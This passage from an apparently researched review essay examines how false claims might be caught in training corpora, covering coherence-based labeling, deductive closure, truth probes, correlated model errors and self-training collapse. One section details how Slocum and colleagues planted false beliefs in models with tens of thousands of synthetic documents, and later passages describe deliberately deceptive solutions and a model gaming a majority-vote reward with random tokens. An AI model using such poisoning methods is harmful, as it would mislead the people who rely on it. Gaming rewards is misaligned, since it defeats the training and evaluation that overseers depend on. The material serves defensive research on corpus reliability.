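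This is external feedback, and it affects the only one of the three tasks that concerns popular misconceptions. Nobody has measured how much of the 90.9% depends on it, so the figure is weak evidence that coherence alone can expose a misconception.

The rule is also hard to apply because it needs competing answers to the same question, and a page in a corpus usually gives only one. A search for contradictions could supply some competing answers, or one could pair each claim with its negation.

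### A cheaper method

Computing mutual predictability takes one model run for every example that already has a label, and this must be repeated for each new label. Labeling 1,000 examples therefore takes at least 500,000 runs. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors. For larger datasets, Wen and colleagues use a variant in which they fine-tune a model on all but one part of the data and use it to relabel that part. Confident learning also predicts labels for held-out data, but in this variant the predictions replace the labels and the procedure repeats.

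Shrivastava and colleagues tried a simpler method, bootstrapped few-shot labeling:

1. Ask the model to label some examples, with no other examples in the prompt.
2. Put eight of these examples in a prompt with their predicted labels, half "true" and half "false", and label a new batch.
3. Put 128 examples from the new batch in a prompt and label the rest.

After each round, they also enforced the consistency rule by accepting the answer with the highest confidence for each question and rejecting the others. The number of runs grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes.

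They measured how much of the accuracy gap between no examples and correctly labeled examples each method closed. If accuracy is 50% with no examples and 70% with correct labels, a method that reaches 68% closes 90% of the gap. Bootstrapping with the rule closed 83% to 100% of the gap when the labels were used as examples in a prompt, and 91% to 99% when they were used for fine-tuning. This is about as good as the published results for ICM.

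Even random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap when used in prompts. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy to within a percentage point of the accuracy with many correct labels. Much of the improvement over the "no examples" column therefore comes from showing the model what the task looks like, which doesn't require searching for coherent labels.

The agreement with answer keys also depended on small datasets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 points. The unsupervised methods they tested mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM at this size.

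They could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Someone without an answer key would not have known when to stop the search. All these tests used roughly balanced data in which truth was the most prominent feature. Canavan and colleagues found that bootstrapping and several other methods did worse without those conditions.

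### Coherent with what?

Coherent labels have an advantage over equally accurate labels that are less coherent. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) compared ICM's labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones, made by changing labels at random. When used as examples in a prompt, the coherent labels led to accuracy about eight points higher on two sets of survey questions. Wen and colleagues had found a similar advantage on their own tasks.

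But the labels in this study were opinions. Mahbub and colleagues named a country or a political affiliation in the prompt, and ICM labeled the answers that this group would give. On a survey covering many countries, examples labeled by ICM gave 71.7% accuracy in predicting each country's most common answer, compared with 71.2% for examples with the real answers. On American political questions, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

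The same search thus works for both Democrats and Republicans, even though they give contradictory answers. It finds labels that fit whichever viewpoint the prompt names, provided the model has learned that viewpoint well. It brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, did worse on three of four datasets with ICM's examples than with no examples. When the prompt names truth instead of a group, the search can only find labels that fit what the model associates with truth.

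### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model:

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

In exact probability theory, the order of the answers does not affect the total. With a real language model it can, so the theory is an approximation.

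In their example, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest never use it and split evenly among four combinations of other sauces, 17.5% each. For either food alone, mayonnaise is the least popular sauce, at 30% compared with 35% for each of the two alternatives. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, with χ = log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the other four combinations.

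ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly from joint probability because it measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others. If everyone who puts mayonnaise on one food also puts it on the other, both conditional probabilities are 1 and P is 0, its highest possible value, even if only 1% of people use mayonnaise. In that case, joint probability would favor one of the common combinations instead. ICM's score therefore gives less protection against a rare but tightly connected set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory whose followers answer every question alike. The score would not rule out such a set, though the search might never reach it.

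The negative of χ is the description length of the answers in bits, so penalizing incoherence is the same as penalizing length, as in the compression argument. Mayonnaise for both answers takes 1.74 bits, and each of the other pairs takes 2.51.

### What the theorem proves

The guarantees start from N questions, picked at random, whose correct answers are known. One then chooses answers to all the questions, known and unknown, that maximize the accuracy on the N known ones minus a penalty:

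penalty = √[(2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)],

where B is the length of the answers in bits and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Qiu and colleagues prove that accuracy on all the questions differs from accuracy on the known ones by no more than this penalty. With 10,000 known answers and δ = 5%, the difference is at most 10 points for a set that takes 100 bits and at most 32 points for one that takes 1,000.

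Qiu and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy. This bound is highest when B is measured with the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available choice.

The theorem assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. If the answers take 100 bits, δ has to be far below 2^−100 (about 10^−30), so the theorem is about extremely unlucky cases. Qiu and colleagues add that the method with the highest guaranteed minimum may not have the best typical performance, and that they have not compared their method with alternatives.

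The guarantee also depends on the N known answers. As N approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit and nothing is guaranteed. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining already supplies the information these answers provide, so maximizing coherence alone should give nearly the same result. They support this with an informal argument.

For a corpus filter, the weakest step is assuming that the pretrained model approximates the process that generates correct answers. Pretraining fits the model to the process that generates web pages, which get most facts right but repeat popular myths.

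### When the myth is more coherent

Suppose a model gives the brain myth a probability of 55% and the correct answer, "nearly all", 45%. It also gives 70% to the statement that a small stroke can disable a person. How probable each pair of answers is depends on whether the model connects the two questions:

| Share of the brain in use | Can a small stroke disable? | Model sees no connection | Model connects them |
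|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percent | Yes | **38.5%** | 30% |
| Ten percent | No | 16.5% | 25% |
| Nearly all | Yes | 31.5% | **40%** |
| Nearly all | No | 13.5% | 5% |

If the model treats the two claims as unrelated, the most coherent pair includes the myth. If it connects them, the correct pair is the most coherent, even though the model still gives the myth a 55% probability on its own. Coherence can therefore correct a false belief that the model would repeat when asked directly.

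Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on a coherent falsehood such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that pretrained knowledge makes most such falsehoods improbable. They add that, for the method to succeed, the truth must be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the model. The example shows that this condition is not sufficient. Without the connection, the correct pair takes 1.67 bits and the average pair takes 1.87, so the condition holds, but the method still chooses the pair with the myth because it takes only 1.38 bits.

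The more popular a myth is, the more related questions are needed for a correct combination of answers to be the most probable. If the model gives the myth a probability of 90%, all the correct combinations together have at most 10%. One related yes-or-no question splits the myth's 90% between two combinations, and the larger must have at least 45%. Three questions split it among eight, and the largest must have at least 11.25%. A correct combination can therefore be the most probable only with four or more related questions, and only if the answers that go with the myth are scattered across many combinations. If the people who repeat the myth also agree about its consequences, a combination containing the myth remains the most probable however many questions one adds.

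Related answers can still expose errors that a model misses in a single answer. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately. But the honest solutions made each other more predictable than the deceptive ones did, so a score that measured this effect favored the honest ones. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, however, and natural errors that follow one false rule might make each other as predictable as honest solutions do.

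In another experiment, greater coherence was unrelated to truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve questions about science and four about personal troubles, then repeatedly rewrote each answer with the others in its prompt. After 2,048 rounds, the science answers had taken on the emotional style of the personal ones. One described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly.

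### Deriving consequences

If coherence corrects a myth only through the myth's connections to other facts, researchers can ask the model to write out those connections. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024), the model starts from a "seed" statement and writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts. It then estimates the probability that each statement is true. A program uses these estimates to find the most probable set of "true" and "false" labels that is consistent with the implications and contradictions. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the statements labeled true.

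Suppose the seed is the brain myth, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model derives the implication that losing most of the brain has no effect (probability 0.1) and the contradictory statement that scans show activity throughout the brain (probability 0.8). If the myth is true, the implication must be true and the contradictory statement false, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012. If the myth is false, the implication can be false and the contradictory statement true, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. The second product is larger, so the method labels the myth false, even though the model gave it a probability above 0.5.

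Labelling a seed true limits which labels the derived statements can take, but labelling it false does not. The derived statements can therefore cause a seed to be labelled false, but they can't cause one to be labelled true if the model rates it as probably false. A faulty implication can also cause a true seed to be labelled false, so Akyürek and colleagues added an optional step in which the model rechecks each implication and contradiction. This step removed nearly half of the statements but barely changed accuracy.

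They tested the method with Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters, on CREAK, a set of claims about people, places and things. The model wrote its own seeds.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 71.7% |
| Training on seeds only | 80.0% |
| Training on seeds, implications and contradictions | 83.5% |
| The same without the consistency step | 77.5% |

These averages come from three runs and have margins of about 3 to 5 points, so it is unclear how much the derived statements add to the seeds. The model called both claims true in 19.2% of contradictory pairs, down from 34.4%. The prompts included a few correctly labeled statements, which is a small amount of external feedback.

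A corpus filter would start from claims in the corpus. In the closest test of this, a model derived implications and contradictions for each CREAK claim and used them to infer whether the claim was true, without any further training. Its verdicts were correct 77.7% of the time.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version, without the consistency step, improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The answers to the seed questions must be right with probability at least p, and a correct related answer in the prompt must raise the model's accuracy by a factor of at least 1/p. For example, if p is 0.8 and the model is right 60% of the time, a correct related answer must raise its accuracy to at least 75%. If the model has learned the same myth across a group of related questions, its answers would probably fail the first condition.

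In the example, if the model gives the brain myth a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.6, the two products become 0.0198 and 0.0072, so the method marks both the myth and its implication as true. Fine-tuning would then teach the model that losing most of the brain has no effect, a claim it had correctly given a probability of only 0.1.

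## Falsehoods the model has already absorbed

A model may have learned a falsehood so thoroughly that its probabilities, answers to related questions and activations all support it. Naturally occurring myths are hard to use for studying this because nobody knows exactly which documents taught them to a model. Slocum and colleagues avoided this problem by planting their own falsehoods.

### Planting a false fact

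For each false fact, the researchers prepared a description of a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. One description claimed that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents that fit the description, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, with an average length of about 500 tokens. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, on the mixture. They repeated this for 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility:

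| Grade | Example | What the original model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing about the event |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle technical claims | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | General science that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
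| Egregious claims | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic physics that plainly contradicts the claim |

The fine-tuned models applied the false facts beyond direct answers, including when they wrote code, gave advice, and made rough estimates of quantities several steps removed from the claim. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The synthetic documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

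This is a problem for methods that look for a conflict between a myth and its consequences, because the model's answers about the consequences had changed too. A model trained only on paraphrases of the description, rather than on varied documents, still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied the claim less often to related ones. A myth that appears in many kinds of writing may therefore be harder to expose through its consequences than one that spreads by copying.

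### Asking the model to check itself

Telling the fine-tuned models that they had just learned something false barely changed their answers. Slocum and colleagues also tried a task closer to filtering, in which they gave each model a passage supporting its false fact and asked what was wrong with the passage. The models usually failed to find the falsehood, except when the fact was among the least plausible.

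Arguing with the fine-tuned models did not help much either. Over four turns, another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, pointed out contradictions that followed from the false fact, but the fine-tuned models mostly kept their answers and often defended them with details from the synthetic documents.

None of four ways of lengthening a model's reasoning consistently reduced its share of false answers. The researchers planted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and tried methods such as asking for up to 30 steps or enforcing a fixed number of tokens. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still answered 450°F.

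The model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved toward the truth on egregious claims and away from it on plausible ones. The researchers stopped the reasoning at about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Current models can reason usefully for much longer, so this result may not apply to them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had not rewarded the model for questioning what it had learned, and that future training might.

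### What the activations show

A model's activations might still distinguish an absorbed falsehood from a truth. To test this, Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the planted facts. For most of the facts, all but the most egregious, the probes classified the false version as true and the original, correct version as false.

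They then tried to build a probe to catch planted falsehoods. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects they had not fine-tuned it on. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and used it to classify the remaining one. Because half of the planted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which subjects came from synthetic documents.

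These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, including claims that contradict general science. They missed all the falsehoods about events after the model's training data ends, and three of the five about earlier events.

The first of these failures is unsurprising, because the model had no information about those events. Slocum and colleagues had also chosen surprising real events, so the false version was often more plausible. The three missed claims about earlier events are more worrying, because the model's original training text contained the truth.

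Even a successful probe may be detecting traces of the synthetic documents' style rather than falsehood, since those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe also needed labeled examples of planted falsehoods, which someone working without external feedback would not have.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a method that needs no such labels. They translated activations from the middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the unmodified Qwen3-8B, these words appeared more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact. In models fine-tuned on one false fact each, the words still appeared for other false facts, but not for the one the model had learned.

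The loss of detection therefore seems to be mostly limited to the falsehood the model has absorbed. The model can still flag others, so learning a few myths does not make it useless as a filter. However, in a separate test, the models fine-tuned on a single false fact also became worse at distinguishing real entities from fictional ones.

These measurements may not show what a model "believes". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that beliefs are hard to attribute to language models, partly because a prompt can sometimes seem to change them. A filter needs only a measurable difference between true claims and absorbed falsehoods, whether or not that difference reflects belief, but neither kind of probe detected one for the most plausible planted facts.

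### When other knowledge protects the model

Models responded differently to egregious claims. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Models were also more likely to abandon such claims under pressure. Extensive related knowledge can thus help a model reject a falsehood even after training on thousands of documents that assert it.

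But models can miss a falsehood even when it conflicts with other things they know. The claim about Roman concrete conflicts with chemistry the models had learned, yet they mostly accepted claims of this kind. Recognizing such a conflict takes reasoning that the models usually did not do, even when asked to look for errors.

The original model's probabilities predicted fairly well which false claims it would absorb during fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive.

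So a claim to which the model already assigns a very low probability is less likely to take hold, and a filter could focus on more plausible claims. It is also better to check new text with a model that has not trained on it. The original Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written. After fine-tuning, each model rated the documents about the false fact it was trained on as more realistic, in some cases more realistic than ordinary web pages. Checking with an earlier model does not help with a myth that has been in every version of the corpus.

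### How few documents are enough

The false answers usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims needed more. Comparing these amounts with the trillions of tokens in a modern training corpus exaggerates the danger, because fine-tuning came last and half of its documents were about the false fact. The same documents scattered through the original corpus would probably have had less effect.

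Studies of deliberately corrupted training data suggest that a few documents that agree with each other can change what a model learns, and that the number needed does not have to grow in proportion to the corpus. A falsehood that is very rare in the corpus can therefore still dominate what the model learns about an obscure subject, so a claim's rarity is poor evidence that it is harmless.

Across several model families with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted the false facts at least as readily as smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from the same number of documents.

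Warnings in the documents had surprisingly little effect. In one experiment, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed the false statements. Both notices made the model less likely to accept egregious claims but made little or no difference for plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognized the notice and identified the documents as false.

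The model could evidently detect these falsehoods when asked, but training on the documents didn't use that ability. This is a reason to filter documents before training by explicitly asking a model whether each one contains falsehoods.

### Common misconceptions

Planted facts differ from natural myths in an important way. The synthetic documents all agreed, whereas a popular myth usually competes with corrections elsewhere in the corpus. *TruthfulQA*, the test from the first section, measures how models handle such myths. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and superstition. Each is a question that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. (The popular answer is arthritis.)

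In the original 2021 tests, people answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. Larger models were generally less truthful. For instance, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 17 percentage points lower than a 125-million-parameter model from the same family. When the researchers changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the problem was not a general lack of knowledge.

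To write over half of the questions, the researchers tried candidates on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it answered correctly, so GPT-3 scored worse than it would have on a random set of misconceptions. They wrote the rest without testing them on a model.

Those results are old, and the finding about size applied to base models of that period. Chat assistants reject many well-known myths, partly because developers train them on human corrections. The test has also been public for years, so later training corpora probably include its questions and answers, and a high score today may reflect memorized corrections.

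Models still often fail to object to false statements, as the first section reported. The problem extends to science, where papers often continue to influence later text after a journal retracts them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, confidently repeats an invalidated claim without adequately accounting for the later correction. This is only one example, so it does not show how common such errors are.

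All these tests are limited to misconceptions that someone already knows are false. A misconception well known enough to appear in a test usually has a written correction somewhere in the corpus, so a model can do well by learning which corrections to repeat. No test of current beliefs can include the harder case, an error that nobody has corrected yet.

### Models trained only on old text

Using old text can avoid this problem, because later generations have found many of its errors. In 1930, for example, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, although books of the time described matching fossils and coastlines on both sides of the Atlantic. One could train a model only on text from before 1931 and test whether it gives this evidence more weight than the prevailing opinion.

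Several language models have been trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a training cutoff in 1913.

Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 is not an adequate substitute. Varnum and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it relates only indirectly to the question. A modern model might doubt the geologists because it has read about plate tectonics, even if it never mentions the theory.

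The published tests mostly measure how surprising later events are to these models. Levine and colleagues tested their model on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The average number of bits it needed per byte rose for events after 1930, particularly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. TypewriterLM and similar models showed a comparable rise on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, while Llama 3.1, trained on modern text, stayed fairly flat.

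If a model's corpus ended in 1930, a filter using this kind of score would flag a true report of the Moon landing as improbable. The same could happen to any discovery that is new to a model's corpus, even one that ends in 2026. A low probability therefore doesn't show whether a statement corrects the period's beliefs or is an ordinary mistake.

Asking the model is not a safe alternative. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examined a model of Classical Chinese that described the internet in the language of Qing dynasty bureaucracy, described artificial intelligence in Buddhist terms, and answered that a cat can be emperor. The grammar was flawless throughout, so the style of these answers gave no sign that the questions were outside the model's knowledge.

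Some researchers have tried a more ambitious test of whether a model can rediscover later science. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave the model descriptions of physical effects that the physics of the time could not explain. When prompted about light knocking electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the later idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed and imitated the wording of old physics texts.

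The article also describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues. They gave a model data on several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The laws the model learned differed from one system to the next, and all were wrong. A model that learns a separate rule for each case has no basis for treating disagreement between the rules as a sign of error. A model can detect a shared error only if it assumes that one rule holds everywhere.

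Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that such failures are structural. On this view, discovery takes more than compressing the available data, because Einstein had very little data that required general relativity. The theory depended on new assumptions, which Zahavy argues language models lack a way to generate.

Even if Zahavy is right, detecting a period's mistakes is often an easier task. To doubt that the continents are fixed, a model only has to notice that the usual explanation fits the fossils badly, not invent plate tectonics. So neither the failures in physics nor the tests of surprise show that models can't question the beliefs of their period.

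The existing models are also a poor basis for a firm conclusion because they are far smaller than the leading models of 2026 and were trained on worse text. Levine and colleagues found that training on old books transcribed by conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

Some later facts also leak into the training text through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. The 1930 model has some knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. If it rejected a false belief of its period, one would have to check that no later correction had leaked in before concluding that it had detected the falsehood without outside help.

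### Asking a second model

A second model can expose a falsehood if it gives the right answer or makes a different mistake. As an earlier section reported, a Llama model repeated only 9.6% of a smaller Qwen model's consistent errors. Other studies are much less encouraging. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

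These figures measure different things. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's consistent errors, including those on which the second model is right, while the 87% covers only models that are wrong. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, and many models choose the same one if it is well written.

Suppose a second model correctly answers 70% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and makes the same mistake as the first on 87% of the rest. Comparing their answers would then miss 0.3 × 0.87, or about 26%, of the first model's errors. If the second model instead chose randomly among three wrong options, the comparison would miss only 10%. The second model is still useful in the first case, but much less than it would be if their errors were independent.

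*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this agreement across three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. On one test, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing randomly among them would agree a third of the time. Real models agreed substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time.

Models tended to share more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. One possible reason is that good models make few careless errors, so their remaining mistakes are mostly on misleading questions. This makes it hard to choose a second model, because the most accurate candidates are also the most likely to repeat the first model's errors.

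A model's confidence does not reliably reveal the falsehoods it has absorbed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident, averaging about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The evidence is only suggestive because the sample is small and not every comparison was statistically significant.

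Adding more models has limited value if their errors overlap. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* takes as a sign that the group has the answer but voting cannot extract it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

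A weighted vote might recover some of the loss, but overlapping errors would also distort any weights estimated from agreement.

Agreement between models can still help detect scattered errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. On 160 questions, no model chose the answer given in the key. At least 36 models chose the same option on seven of these questions, and six of the seven were faulty because either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

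When nearly all the models disagree with a recorded answer, that is therefore a good reason to have someone check it. The models had presumably learned the right answers from other text, which a mistake in one answer key did not affect. A popular myth is different because it appears in the text that all the models learned from.

The best second model for catching a myth would be one trained on text without it. Such models are hard to find because, as Levine and colleagues point out, nearly all modern models are trained on web text or on the output of other models that were. A model trained on a separate collection, such as medical records, might reject the brain myth, but its evidence would come from outside the original corpus, so its output would be a form of external feedback.

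## Retraining a model on its own selection

Several methods in earlier sections end by training a model on labels it produced, usually only once. Someone cleaning a corpus might want to repeat this, using each retrained model to judge the claims again. Researchers call this self-training. It often works at first and then leads to collapse, a fall in accuracy or variety that can occur while the model's own score keeps rising. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, because researchers can measure the model's accuracy against known answers that it never trains on.

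### Majority vote as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. Without an answer key, the reward can come from a majority vote. The model writes several solutions to a problem. Each solution whose final answer matches the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

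*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives the effect of one update. Suppose the new model maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model:

Σ q(y)·r(y) − β·Σ q(y)·ln[q(y)/π(y)],

where π(y) is the current probability of a solution y, q(y) is its new probability, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum is at q(y) proportional to π(y)·e^(r(y)/β). So the update multiplies the probability of every solution with the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the majority answer has a total probability of p, its new probability is

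p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Put another way, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is correct. With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts just ahead of the correct one soon displaces it:

| Answer | Start | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, most frequent | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Correct | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
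| All others together | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

The same formula helps when errors are scattered. If a model assigns a 30% probability to 1648 as the date of the Peace of Westphalia, and no more than 5% to any other year, three updates raise the probability of 1648 to 54%, 76% and then 90%.

These are idealized full steps, but in practice each update moves only part of the way. The researchers trained a model separately on each of four problems, taking 1,024 samples for each vote. On each problem, the majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the probability and reached about 99% after 50 updates.

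They also prove that repeating the updates drives the majority answer's probability to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the full step. The gap between that probability and 1 then shrinks geometrically. With full steps, each update eventually multiplies the gap by e^(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1. In the limit, the model produces only solutions that end in the answer that won the first vote, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

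The first assumption holds only with many samples. If the example above used only eight samples and the other answers were widely scattered, the correct answer would win the first vote about 44% of the time, and in those cases training would push the model toward it.

Filtering a corpus can have the same effect as these updates. Suppose a share p of the pages on a subject support the majority claim and the rest contradict it, a filter deletes a fraction d of the contradicting pages, and the retrained model matches the frequencies in the remaining text. The new share is p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)], which is the formula above with 1/(1 − d) in place of e^(1/β). If 90% of the pages about the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains repeat it, and each round deletes half of the pages that correct it, the myth's share rises to 94.7% after one round, 97.3% after two and 98.6% after three.

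### Early gains and later decline

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters by majority vote. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and was rewarded for those that reached its most common answer. With each of three training sets, its peak accuracy on new competition problems was roughly double the original model's. With two of the sets, the peak was about as high as with training on the true answers.

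The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final level reached by training on true answers, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model then wrote essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because the vote is always unanimous when the model always gives the same answer.

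*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports the same rise and fall for a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model. The experiments covered five kinds of reward and varied four training settings for each. Nearly all the runs eventually declined. With the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through DAPO.

Voting over more solutions made the model collapse sooner. Runs with 32 solutions per problem collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Voting over more solutions identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, but it also trains the model more strongly toward that answer.

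Other rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole solution, the model learned to write very short solutions, because longer texts tend to be less probable. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to longer solutions, because a model can lower the average by adding repetitive, predictable text. Majority voting was among the slowest rewards to degrade.

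The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence in each solution as the reward, to see whether training corrects mistakes or only makes the model more confident. On 22 problems, the model became more certain without changing whether its top answer was right. Two of the other answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the decline. The first is to stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers, which is external feedback. They needed only 1% of the DAPO problems for this. The second is to let the original model vote once on every problem and keep those labels fixed. Training then stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. The last is to train only on the one-third of problems where the votes agree most, which prevented collapse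 for three passes and requires no known answers.

To filter a corpus, the second method would collect all the verdicts from one model before any retraining. Because the verdicts are fixed, they can't drift toward a single answer, but any errors would remain. The third method would keep the brain myth in the training data, because votes on a popular myth tend to agree.

### Wrong votes that help on other problems

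The theorem about majority votes treats each problem in isolation. In practice, the same network learns from all the problems, so training on one can affect its answers to others.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports training a model on its own votes on 32 problems, selected because the model's majority answer to each was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the correct answers, yet the model had improved on two sets of competition problems that it had not trained on.

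*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step adds up the adjustments from all the problems in a batch. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in the main model's first batch, but the combined update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of them.

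Each adjustment is a vector, a list of changes to the network's parameters. If B of them have length 1 and an average cosine of ρ with each other, their sum has a length of

√[B·(1 + (B − 1)·ρ)].

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The sum of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of 10, while the sum of 100 identical ones has a length of 100. Errors in unrelated directions therefore become small compared with a signal that problems share, even if many labels are wrong.

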